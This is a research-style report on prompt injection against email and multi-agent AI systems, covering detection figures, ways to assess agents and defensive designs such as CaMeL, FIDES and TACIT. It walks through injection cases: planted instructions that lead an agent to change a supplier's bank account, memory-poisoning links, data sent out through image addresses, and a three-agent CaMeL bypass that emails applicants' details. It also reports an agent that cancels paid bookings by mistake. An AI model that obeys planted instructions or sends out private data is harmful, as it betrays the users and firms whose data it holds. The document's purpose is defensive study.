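The *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) from Check Point Research, part of a large security company, found that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of everything observed in May. Detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long inputs are more typical of attacks that arrive inside documents, web pages and other retrieved content, so Check Point considers the rise consistent with indirect injection becoming a practical threat.

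The figures do not establish this, though it is a reasonable inference. They do not separate email from other content, and they count detections rather than cases where an agent obeyed the instructions or data was sent out. Check Point also observes that agents were processing larger blocks of outside text as more organisations adopted them. A detector that scans more long and unfamiliar documents may raise more false alarms, even if attackers do nothing new.

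When real attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99 per cent of hostile inputs but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag about 0.5 per cent of all inputs, and only about 2 per cent of those will be real attacks. These numbers are invented, and Check Point's detector may be much better, but a detection rate below 1 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing the detector's error rate.

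A detector can also correctly flag something suspicious but misclassify its purpose. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used a technique familiar from prompt injection research. The attackers used it to get financial bait past ordinary mail filters, not to instruct an AI model. A company that counted every appearance of the technique as an attack on AI would have recorded a huge increase in such attacks that week.

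Researchers can measure hostile instructions more reliably on the public web than in email, because they can scan a known number of pages. Check Point cites a study that examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted instructions, or one per 78,000 addresses. Some were sabotage, and others came from marketers who wanted AI tools to describe their products favourably. A similar scan by Google, summarised by daily.dev, found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and simple experiments. The malicious cases were unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

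Those rates don't apply to email, because the sender can choose the victim and tailor the message to that person's job, as the invoice fraudsters did, whereas a web page reaches only the agents that happen to visit it. Only mail providers and security companies can scan private mailboxes, and none of the companies above has published the number of hostile instructions per million emails received, which would be the most useful figure.

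### Whether anyone has lost data

Barracuda, Sublime and Proofpoint describe attempts and tools. Published accounts of their work up to early December 2026 include no confirmed theft of data through an email agent. Check Point's trend counts detections rather than confirmed thefts. Microsoft and Cato reported no known victims of the Copilot flaws. In May, the security company Darktrace said there were only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection of any kind. These reports support the claim that confirmed cases are rare, but they don't show that there have been none.

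The clearest successful attacks in the real world so far have been commercial manipulation. According to Check Point, Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions placed in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link saved a lasting note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses trying to improve their own recommendations, and no files were taken. The cases show that outsiders can change an assistant's saved notes in real use, which lets an attack continue after a session ends.

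Thefts could easily go unrecorded. Some attacks leave no sign in the agent's reply, and an investigator who later discovers the theft may blame a stolen password or the employee. A company that identifies the cause may have no duty to publish it and may have reasons not to.

Filters can probably recognise instructions that openly compete with the user's request more easily than the tailored emails that worked best for Wu and colleagues. The attacks that security companies catch and publicise may therefore be weaker than the ones that get through, although nobody has measured this on real mail.

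Vendors' counts of attempts may be too high because they include attacks on filters and false alarms, while the public record probably understates the number of thefts. Averaging the two figures would not produce a sensible estimate.

Proofpoint's researchers suspect that attacks are few because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. If they are right, the low number is a result of attackers' habits and is weak evidence of how well agents would resist an attack. Proofpoint published that view in July 2026, two months before Meta launched Muse, and the number of agents worth attacking has since grown by millions.

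## Methods for assessing an agent

An organisation can identify which of its agents have the three-capability combination before an attack happens. It needs to list what each agent reads, what private data it can reach and how it can act or send information, then check which agents have all three capabilities. The published methods differ mainly in the source of that list, which may be an operating system's own records, design documents, program code or stored settings. The list shows what a hostile email could achieve if the model follows its instructions, but not how likely the model is to follow them.

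### Checking a whole team

Meta's Agents Rule of Two applies to one agent at a time. Alhindi extends it to a team of agents that pass work to each other, using a small firm's accounts-payable office as the example. The team runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel mathematically proven to keep programs apart. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, and the kernel blocks any call or message the compartment has no permission to make. Alhindi fixes all these permissions before the system starts, so software can read them in advance.

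The team has five agents. Only the email agent reads supplier email. The invoice agent gets the invoices from it and compares them with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments and the payment agent makes them. The coordinator takes requests from the user, hands out the work and maintains the bank's list of payees. All except the email agent can also write to a shared ledger that records who did what.

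The check has four steps:

1. List the functions that each agent can call. Give each function whichever of three labels apply: U for untrusted input, P for private data and C for the power to act or send. They correspond to A, B and C in Meta's rule.
2. Draw an arrow from agent *x* to agent *y* wherever *x* can pass text to *y*. This is possible if *x* hands work or a reply to *y*, or if *x* writes to a tool that *y* reads.
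3. Start from the agents with a U function and follow the arrows to find every agent that untrusted text can reach. Call this set R(U). Do the same for private data to get R(P).
4. Flag any agent that belongs to both R(U) and R(P) and has a C function.

The labels apply to individual functions because one tool can offer several. The bank tool can approve a payment, make a payment, check the bank's status and add a payee, and no agent in the team can call all four functions.

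| Agent | Untrusted input (U) | Private data (P) | Power to act (C) | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier mailbox | – | – | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | – | Firm's records | Ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | – | Bank status | Payees, ledger, stopping an agent | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Approval | – | Firm's records | Approving, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
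| Payment | – | Bank status | Paying, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |

Every agent passes when checked alone, because the four with private data and the power to act never open the mailbox. But the email agent passes text from the mailbox to the invoice agent, which reports to the coordinator and writes notes in the ledger that the approval and payment agents read. Text from a supplier's email can therefore reach all four. Closing the ledger route would not be enough for the approval and payment agents to pass, because the coordinator also hands work to both.

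By the same reasoning, an assessor can flag an agent that has no direct access to private data. If one agent passes it text from email and another passes it private records, it has all three properties.

Alhindi ran the team 40 times to test the prediction. The mailbox contained two honest invoices and an email that seemed to come from a supplier's usual address. That email included a genuine invoice and planted instructions to change the supplier's bank account. The instructions reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and it changed the account in 7. In one of those 7, it also replaced the other two suppliers' accounts. No money went to the attacker because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

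A few trial runs could easily have missed this. If the coordinator makes the change in 7 of 40 runs, the chance that five runs all look clean is (33/40)⁵, or about 38 per cent. Finding the route with the check does not depend on chance, but the check can't measure how often attacks along it succeed.

To repair the team, Alhindi replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts four fields from each invoice: the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. No model reads the rest of the email. The check then found that untrusted text could not reach any agent, and in 40 more runs the instructions reached no agent and no account changed. This result depends on the check's assumption that the extracted fields are trusted. If a supplier could write a sentence in the name field, the check would still pass the team. The repair also works only for tasks that need a few fixed fields,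 which excludes tasks such as summarising customers' messages, where the team has to read the text itself.

The answer is trustworthy mainly because the kernel enforces the same list of permissions that the check reads, so an agent cannot use a route missing from the list. In most organisations, permissions are scattered across access tokens, shared folders, network rules and program code, so an assessor who draws the arrows by hand may miss some. Even Alhindi's five-agent team produced a permissions report of 60,207 lines.

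The agents send their conversations to an outside language model through a relay on the host computer. The kernel doesn't control this relay, and Alhindi trusts it. The seL4 proofs don't cover the prototype's configuration. The check requires the team's membership to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't work for agents that create other agents while running. The live evidence comes from one team, one hostile email and one model, gpt-4o-mini.

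Earlier tools looked for the same combination but did not cover a whole team of agents. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, previewed "toxic flow analysis", which searches for dangerous combinations of tools. Alhindi objects that assessors apply it to one agent at a time, using a configuration that nothing enforces.

Labelling one supplier's tools at a time can also miss the combination. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts the tools of 1,360 MCP servers, which supply tools to agents, by whether they take in outside content, read private data or access the network. It finds that 370 servers had at least one such tool, but only two had all three kinds. Reviewing each server separately would therefore pass nearly all of them, although an agent connected to several could easily have all three.

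### Rating one deployment with attack trees

The team check gives a yes or no for each agent. A manager choosing between repairs also needs to know how bad each outcome would be and which control would make a difference. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts an established risk-assessment guide from the US standards institute NIST for this purpose. The method, whose full name is Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, has four stages.

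The assessor first collects the design documents, source code and configuration, and diagrams where data flows and where it crosses from trusted to untrusted parts of the system. Staff at the organisation then rate how much harm the organisation would suffer if an attacker read, altered or blocked each asset. For each serious outcome, the assessor builds an attack tree, which breaks the outcome into the objectives an attacker must achieve and the routes to each objective in this system. Finally, the assessor rates the routes and combines the ratings into a level of risk.

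In the worked example, a developer uses the personal agent OpenClaw to help run an online booking business. The agent reads and answers customers' support email, can query the customer database, and takes instructions through the messaging service Telegram. In one of nine scenarios, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment, and the agent sends other customers' personal details to the attacker.

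To succeed, the attacker must achieve two objectives, taking control of the model and getting the data out. Each objective gets the likelihood rating of its easiest route, because the attacker will choose that route. The likelihood of the whole scenario is the lower of the two ratings, since the attack needs both objectives. The impact is High because the case involves customers' personal data. The risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

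| Controls | Taking control of the model | Getting data out | Scenario likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Sandbox with no network access | High | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Sandbox, list of permitted recipients, removal of links that carry data | High | Low | Low | Moderate (3) |

The sandbox did not change the rating, because it stopped the agent's own commands from contacting the internet, but the tool that sends messages runs outside it. The agent could also put data into the address of an image, and the Telegram program would load that image automatically, much as in EchoLeak. The risk fell only when controls covered every remaining way to send data out. No control changed the first column, because the agent's job is to read customers' email.

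Van hamme and colleagues calculated the drop from 9 to 3 from expert ratings and did not attack the system before and after adding the controls. They deliberately use coarse scales, but a single grade can still change the result. Their tables give a Moderate rating to a route that is well within the attacker's skill but has little chance of getting past the controls. If an assessor put even one of the blocked exits in that category, the same controls would reduce the risk only to High (6).

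The Low rating for email also assumes the attacker isn't on the list of permitted recipients. A support agent has to answer customers, and in this scenario the attacker is a customer. If the list included everyone who writes in, the agent could still put other people's records in its reply, as Zenity's replica of a customer-service agent did. The developer would also have to limit which records the agent can look up, or have a person check the replies.

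MATRA covers attacks and also accidents, which the other methods here largely leave out. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves "unpaid" out of the database command and cancels every booking that old, including paid ones. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk High (6), or Moderate (3) if the agent can only read the database. Read-only access would not prevent the theft of customer records, since a thief only needs to read them.

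An attack tree contains only the routes the analyst already knows or finds in published lists of attacks. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that measuring risk by the easiest route may understate it where several moderate routes interact. They recommend also counting the workable routes. They have demonstrated the method on only one agent, so applying it to a team like Alhindi's would require extending it to cover text that passes between agents.

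### Tracing data between skills

Attack trees take expert time, and an organisation whose staff install add-on skills every week cannot draw a new one for each installation. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* describes KnotScryer, software that looks for dangerous combinations automatically. It reads each skill's description and code and summarises what data the skill takes in, what it gives out and what it can do. It then links one skill's output to another skill's input if four conditions hold:

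- the type of data fits;
- the agent can see the output;
- the agent can supply the input;
- the skills' files contain evidence of both.

The software follows these links from private or untrusted data to a forbidden action, such as sending private data out without authorisation. It drops a path if any step cleans the data or asks for explicit permission. To verify the remaining paths, it traces a marker along each one and has a language model judge whether a single plausible task would connect the steps.

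The researchers ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that the public registry ClawHub had labelled clean, and it reported 612 dangerous chains. They then tried to exploit all 612 in an isolated network, using three agent frameworks and three models. They made up to two attempts per chain with each of the nine combinations of framework and model. On average, 79.2 per cent of the chains worked at least once.

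KnotScryer is highly accurate for the chains it reports. With the model GLM-5.1, attacks worked in 85.6 per cent of tests. The researchers also built two simpler detectors, one that pairs skills by risk labels and one that checks only whether data types fit. With the same model, attacks worked in 16.5 and 18.2 per cent of tests on samples of their candidates. The rates are not exactly comparable, because the simpler detectors' candidates came from 1,062 popular skills and KnotScryer's came from the full set.

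However, KnotScryer probably misses far more chains than it finds. Among the 1,062 popular skills, it reported 13 chains, while the detector based on risk labels reported 829,462 candidates. In a sample of those candidates, 1.6 per cent worked on OpenCode, the framework where they worked least often. If that rate held for all of them, about 13,000 would work. The researchers' experiment with looser conditions suggests the same thing. When they dropped the requirement that the agent can see the output, KnotScryer reported 126 chains, of which about 50 (40 per cent) worked. This is several times as many as the stricter version reported in total.

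KnotScryer is useful for producing a short list of skill combinations that deserve attention, but a clean result is weak evidence that a set of skills is safe. The researchers say they cannot measure what share of all dangerous chains they found, and KnotScryer ignores data that passes between skills through shared files, environment variables or outside systems.

Checking skills one at a time is not enough to assess how they could combine. In 84 of the 612 chains, a scanner from Cisco had rated every skill safe. In another 522, it had flagged at least one. An organisation that refused every flagged skill would therefore have avoided most of these chains, but the scanner's warnings would not have shown how the skills could combine.

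In the control run of the email demonstration described earlier, the researchers removed the agent's sending skill and the attack failed. The attacker had known which skills the agent had, and the hostile email asked for the sending skill by name, so in the control run it requested a skill the agent no longer had. The result shows that this attack depended on that skill, but not that an agent with another way to send information out would have been safe.

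Other software examines the agent's own code. *ACaM* (2026) describes an analyser that traces data through the code by fixed rules and uses a language model only for questions the rules leave open. The model cannot overturn what the rules have established. The analyser does not rely on tools' own descriptions, which can be wrong or out of date.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) addresses whether the model controls the values passed to a sensitive operation. One agent may let the model choose an email's recipient, while another overwrites that choice with a fixed address, which is safer. A third may let the model choose but check the recipient before sending. An inventory that records only "can send email" would treat all three alike.

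### Searching stored settings for risky email tools

A company with hundreds of agents may need a quick way to decide which ones to examine first. In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes in agents built with Copilot Studio, with ready-made searches that find them in the settings stored by its security product, Defender. Several involve access, such as sharing an agent with the whole company, requiring no login, or letting it run with its creator's permissions. Others involve forgotten connections and agents whose owners have left. The rest include passwords written into an agent's logic, web requests with risky settings, unreviewed MCP tools and agents with no instructions.

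The mistake most relevant to data theft is giving the agent an email tool that lets the model set the recipient and contents at run time. An attacker who takes over the model through a hostile message can then control both. Microsoft observes that builders often add such a tool for testing or notifications and never restrict the recipient.

Microsoft's technical reference includes a search query for finding this mistake. The query takes the latest record of each agent, keeps those in which the model selects its own tools, and looks for Outlook's standard action for sending email. It reports an agent only if the builder left every input of that action for the model to fill in. If the builder fixed the subject line but left the recipient open, the query misses the agent, even though a hijacked model could still send data to anyone.

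*Copilot Studio AI Agents* describes a companion search for agents set up to send email outside the organisation. It may also miss this case, because the stored settings contain no outside address until the model chooses one.

Maester, a set of automated security tests for Microsoft's cloud services, includes a test for AI agents that could leak data by email. Maester's *MT.1116* describes the test as covering agents that let AI-generated content influence an email's recipient, subject or text, and recommends restricting recipients to a fixed list. However, the code, Maester's *Test-MtAIAgentEmailExfiltration.ps1*, only searches the description of each agent's tools for seven names, such as "Outlook" and "Send an email", and fails any agent that has one of them. It does not check recipients, so an agent restricted to a fixed list still fails.

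The two tests therefore give different results for the same agents. The table assumes that the model selects the agent's tools and that the stored description of an Outlook tool contains one of Maester's names.

| How the agent sends email | Microsoft's search | Maester's test |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook, with every input left to the model | Reports it | Fails it |
| Outlook, with a fixed subject but an open recipient | Misses it | Fails it |
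| Outlook, with a fixed recipient | Does not report it | Fails it |
| Another mail service with an unrelated name | Misses it | Passes it |

Maester's test is safer for finding candidates, and Microsoft's is better for picking out the most exposed agents. Neither test checks whether the agent reads untrusted content or private data, so a result from either justifies a closer look but doesn't establish that the agent has the combination. Both tests concentrate on email, so an agent that sends data through a web request or an image in its answer needs a different check. Neither Microsoft nor Maester gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for its test.

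A clean result may also mean that the test had nothing to examine. Microsoft's searches return no results if the organisation has not connected the services that fill the table. Maester is clearer, because it marks its test as skipped if it can't obtain any agent data. But if the record of a single agent's tools is empty or unreadable, it leaves that agent out and can still report success for the rest.

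After the search, Microsoft recommends asking the agent's owner whether the business needs the email tool, limiting the tool to approved domains or fixed recipients, and repeating the review periodically. The owner can also provide information that the settings do not contain, such as who writes the documents that the agent searches.

### What the methods need and what they miss

An organisation can apply MATRA to an agent's design before building it, while Microsoft's searches work only on existing agents.

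| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi's team check | Enforced permissions and a label for every function | Wrong labels, channels outside the kernel's control | A new agent, tool or link between agents |
| MATRA | Design documents, code, settings and staff who can rate harm | Routes the analyst doesn't know, text passed between agents | A new kind of attack, a change in design or controls |
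| KnotScryer | Skills' descriptions and code | Shared files, chains that its conditions exclude | A new or updated skill |
| Microsoft's email search | Stored settings of registered agents and a licence | Partly fixed inputs, other ways of sending | A change in settings or ownership |
| Maester's email test | Stored details of Copilot Studio agents' tools | Mail services with other names, whether the recipient is fixed | A new or changed tool |

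Assessors can easily leave out outbound channels that they don't think of as tools. Alhindi's check labels functions that an agent calls, but showing an answer to the user isn't one of them. If the program that displayed the coordinator's answers loaded outside images, data could leave by a route that the check doesn't cover. MATRA's example includes that route because its analysts already knew of the technique. An assessor using the same method before EchoLeak might well have left it out.

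A wrong label does as much harm as a missing channel, and it can be harder to notice. Alhindi labels the firm's records as private but not as untrusted. Suppose the firm later lets suppliers upload delivery notes to those records. This doesn't change any agent's tools or permissions, so the firm may see no reason to repeat the check. If it repeats the check with the old labels, the repaired team still passes, although suppliers' text now reaches agents that can approve payments. An organisation therefore needs to review separately who can write to each source whenever it opens a folder, form or mailbox to outsiders.

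An assessment can also go out of date without any change by the organisation, because the vendor of a hosted assistant adds features and alters controls. On 1 July 2026, Microsoft moved its security functions for Copilot Studio agents to a new product, Agent 365. Organisations without a suitable licence lost the security searches, and those with one had to rewrite their saved searches for a new table. Organisations that had already set up rules in Agent 365 to block certain actions had to define them again, because the old rules stopped blocking that day. A June assessment that relied on those rules would have been wrong in July unless someone had acted on the notice of the change.

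According to Microsoft, the new table keeps repeated snapshots of each agent, so an assessor can compare its current settings with those from the last review. An organisation cannot assess an agent that is missing from its inventory. Microsoft's inventory covers agents that Defender discovers on employees' computers and agents registered with Agent 365, including some built on other companies' platforms. For an individual computer, Snyk's *Agent Scan* lists the installed agents, MCP servers and skills before scanning them for threats.

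### Where a live test has to supplement the list

Reading code and settings can miss what an agent does when it runs. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities (2026)* tests this with nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Code analysis detected both servers written in Python but gave clean reports for all seven written in JavaScript, which the analyser could not read properly. Running the servers and monitoring their behaviour detected all nine. This is a small test of one tool, and a better analyser would close much of the gap.

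Scanners can miss harmful instructions written in plain language, because there may be no suspicious code to find. *AgentTrap* (2026) reports that the best outside scanner flagged only 50 of 91 tasks involving malicious skills. It probably missed the rest because their harmful steps looked like part of an ordinary workflow. The paper concludes that scanning beforehand removes some obvious risks but cannot show that a particular model, framework and environment will handle a malicious skill safely.

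KnotScryer's results varied widely with the agent's set-up. With the same model, GPT-5.5, 96.9 per cent of the 612 chains worked on OpenCode but only 51.1 per cent on OpenClaw. The researchers attribute the differences between frameworks partly to OpenClaw's gateway, which controls some skill calls and blocks certain network requests. The skills and the possible routes between them were identical, so analysing the skills alone could not have predicted the difference.

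A live test is also the only way to confirm that a boundary works as documented. Cato's researchers showed by experiment that Microsoft's documentation of Copilot's code sandbox was wrong. An assessor using any of the other methods described here would probably have accepted that documentation, because those methods involve entering such a control as a fact. The test has to keep recording after the agent's last reply, or it will miss delayed leaks like the one through Copilot's generated files.

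Live tests cover only the attacks that somebody tries. If the true success rate of Alhindi's email against the repaired team were 7 per cent, the attack would still fail 40 times in a row about one time in 18. The better reason to trust the repair is that the team no longer has a route for the email's text to travel. If an assessor does find such a route, live attacks can show how readily the agent uses it. Van hamme and colleagues suggest replacing some of the expert guesses in their ratings with results from such attacks.

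## Experiments with designs that keep the capabilities apart

Alhindi's fix was to keep language models away from the suppliers' email. That does not suit an assistant that has to summarise messages, find addresses in them and draft replies, so several research groups have looked for ways to let a model read hostile text without allowing that text to control what the agent does.

### One model reads and another acts

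In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tool calls and passes data between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email from the controller, which stores it in a variable and returns only the variable's name. When the privileged model requests a summary of that variable, the controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the result in another variable. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display the summary, whose text it has not received. An instruction in the email may take over the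 quarantined model, but that model can't call a tool.

The pattern guarantees that text from a stranger cannot determine which tool call is made. The guarantee fails if the user pastes hostile text into their own request, or if the controller passes the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model. Willison allows an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, because ordinary software can check that the answer is one of them.

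Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use than a single model, and a later feature that let untrusted text through to the privileged model would remove the protection. An attacker who hijacked a summary could also use it to try to persuade the user to copy private data to the attacker's website. Willison proposed the pattern but reported no measurements.

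### The right plan with the wrong address

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the pattern. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But only the quarantined model may read the notes, so it has to extract the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker even though every step runs as planned.

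Fixing the plan in advance determines which tools run and in what order (control flow), but not what values the tools receive (data flow). In Dongol's formal account, an injection against a fixed plan can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong, but the plan then uses that answer. In one of Dongol's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan was always going to send, so the attacker doesn't need to add a sending step.

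What an attacker can change depends on where each value comes from. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The user names the boss in the request, so a malicious calendar entry can't redirect the email, but it can still change the body, which comes from the calendar.

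### CaMeL on a single email

Google DeepMind responded with CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which keeps the two models and also tracks where every value came from. In Willison's worked example, which involves no attack, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, which fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. The reminder's subject and text are already in the program, because the model could write them from the request.
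2. A purpose-built interpreter, the software that executes the program, fetches the email and labels it as a possible source of untrusted text.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address and has to return it in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies recognise Bob's address, the reminder goes out. If not, the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

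If the email had been hostile, the quarantined model might have returned a different address at step 3. The policy would then have stopped the message at step 4, unless the false address was also trusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record who may read a value as well as its source. A policy can therefore also refuse to send a confidential document to a correct address if the recipient isn't on the document's list of readers.

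CaMeL gives a stronger guarantee than the original pattern, because even an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model cannot add a step to the plan or get a value past a policy that forbids it. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the labels are right and that somebody has written suitable policies. A policy that allows messages to anyone in the address book won't stop a reminder from going to the wrong colleague, and one that checks only recipients won't block a false statement in the text.

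CaMeL's developers do not regard prompt injection as solved. Organisations or users have to write and update the policies, and frequent approval requests tire people out. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. He still called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He also noted a privacy benefit, because the company that runs the privileged model sees only the request, and a smaller quarantined model could process the mail on the user's own computer.

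Labels can miss information that a choice reveals. Suppose a plan sends one harmless message if the quarantined model answers yes and a different one if it answers no. Neither message contains private data, but an injection can make the answer depend on a private note, so whoever sees which message arrives learns something about the note. Dongol shows that labels allow this leak if they follow only the data. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close it by also labelling whatever depends on such a choice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar gap in CaMeL's tracking when the program skips a branch. According to the paper, a single leaked bit is unremarkable for such systems, and reviewers should look harder at the places where developers deliberately relaxed the guarantee to keep the system usable.

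CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long plan can fail at its last step after the agent has completed all the others. CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, adds a check before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every route that execution could take. A model checker then exhaustively searches the map for a route that breaks a written rule, such as one that forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from untrusted text. If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan. The map assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. CaMeL must still check rules that depend on an actual value, such as whether an address is on an approved list, as the program runs.

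### Protected agents that pass work to each other

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and its protection can fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator took the user's request, a second agent read a database and a third sent messages. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on the chat service Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

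The coordinator and the database agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction in it, into its request to the messaging agent. An agent running CaMeL treats its user's request as trusted, and the messaging agent's user was the coordinator. The messaging agent therefore planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

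The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the retrieved data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction. They tested it with five models on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark extended to teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The team completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

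Separate CaMeL agents already stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark, so the drop from 0.2 per cent to zero is weak evidence of how much multi-CaMeL adds. The demonstration is better evidence that the gap matters, because an attacker who knows how a team divides its work can target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their results cover hostile text that changes a plan but not hostile text that corrupts a value.

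### When the email has to decide the next step

All these designs work best when the agent can plan before it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents that do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

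"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six ways to keep the capabilities apart, including the dual-model pattern and having the model write a program, as in CaMeL. A simpler design fixes the list of tool calls in advance. In the most restrictive design, the model chooses from ready-made actions and never sees the results. Another gives each document to a separate model that may answer only yes or no, so in a search for invoices, the worst a hostile file can do is be wrongly counted as one. The last removes the user's words from the context before the model writes its reply, which is useful when the user may be the attacker.

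They expect a fixed plan to limit an email and calendar assistant very little, because the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. They give examples but no measurements. In one example, the user wants to tell regular collaborators about a holiday. The assistant doesn't know in advance who they are or how many there are, but a flexible enough plan can allow for that.

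Microsoft researchers tested the idea with a system named FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the planning model has to know about the data. Among the office tasks, which include email and calendars, 47.5 per cent only required moving data between tools, another 47.5 per cent required a quarantined model to process some text, and in 5 per cent the content determined the next action. That agrees with Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. But the content determined the next action in 44 per cent of banking tasks and 43 per cent of Slack tasks. People may well ask an email agent to "deal with" their inbox, which is much more open-ended than a benchmark task.

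FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol can read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan can read the other, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. One policy then permits a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. Another permits the agent to send data only to people allowed to read it. Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass on without processing the text.

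The design handles some decisions that depend on content by limiting the information that reaches the planning model. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model receives only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without reading them. A malicious email could create a bogus meeting this way but couldn't make the agent do anything else. The planning model can also give the quarantined model a list of actions to choose from, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The list should not include anything that the user wouldn't want a stranger to trigger.

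If a short answer isn't enough, FIDES lets the planning model read the email in full. The whole context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on. Without a person's approval, the agent can't carry out a request such as "do what this email asks", even if the user has a good reason for it, because the policy does not distinguish the request from an injection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), on agents that operate a computer's screen, likewise notes that the privileged model cannot plan some tasks without seeing the untrusted content, which would break the isolation.

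FIDES provably stops confidential data from flowing directly to anyone who isn't allowed to see it. It does not cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee impractical because it would forbid almost any outwardly visible action once the agent had read something confidential.

### Rules built into the programming language

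*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that enforces the separation before the agent's code runs. The agent writes a program in the language Scala instead of calling tools one by one. In TACIT, a "capability" is an object in the program that grants a permission, such as access to one folder or one website. Scala's compiler, which checks the program before it runs, can track which capabilities each part uses.

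TACIT puts confidential data in a sealed container. The agent's program can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, so they can't write a file, contact a website or print anything. If the agent writes code that would send the contents out, the compiler rejects it. A separate, trusted model can summarise the contents, and the summary stays sealed. The user sees the actual text on screen, while the agent's main model receives only asterisks.

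The researchers placed invented secrets in a software project and ran 131 trials on each of two models. Of these, 120 paired an ordinary task with a planted injection, and in the other 11 the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. Neither model leaked a secret with the protection on. With it off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

Those counts give only modest support for TACIT as a defence against injections. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without help, and MiniMax followed three. Most of the leaks came from users asking for secrets, which is a different problem from a hostile email. The compiler's guarantee is stronger evidence, since it applies however the attacker phrases the message. The guarantee depends on the compiler, TACIT's library and the trusted model behaving as intended, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or outside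 programs that the agent may start.

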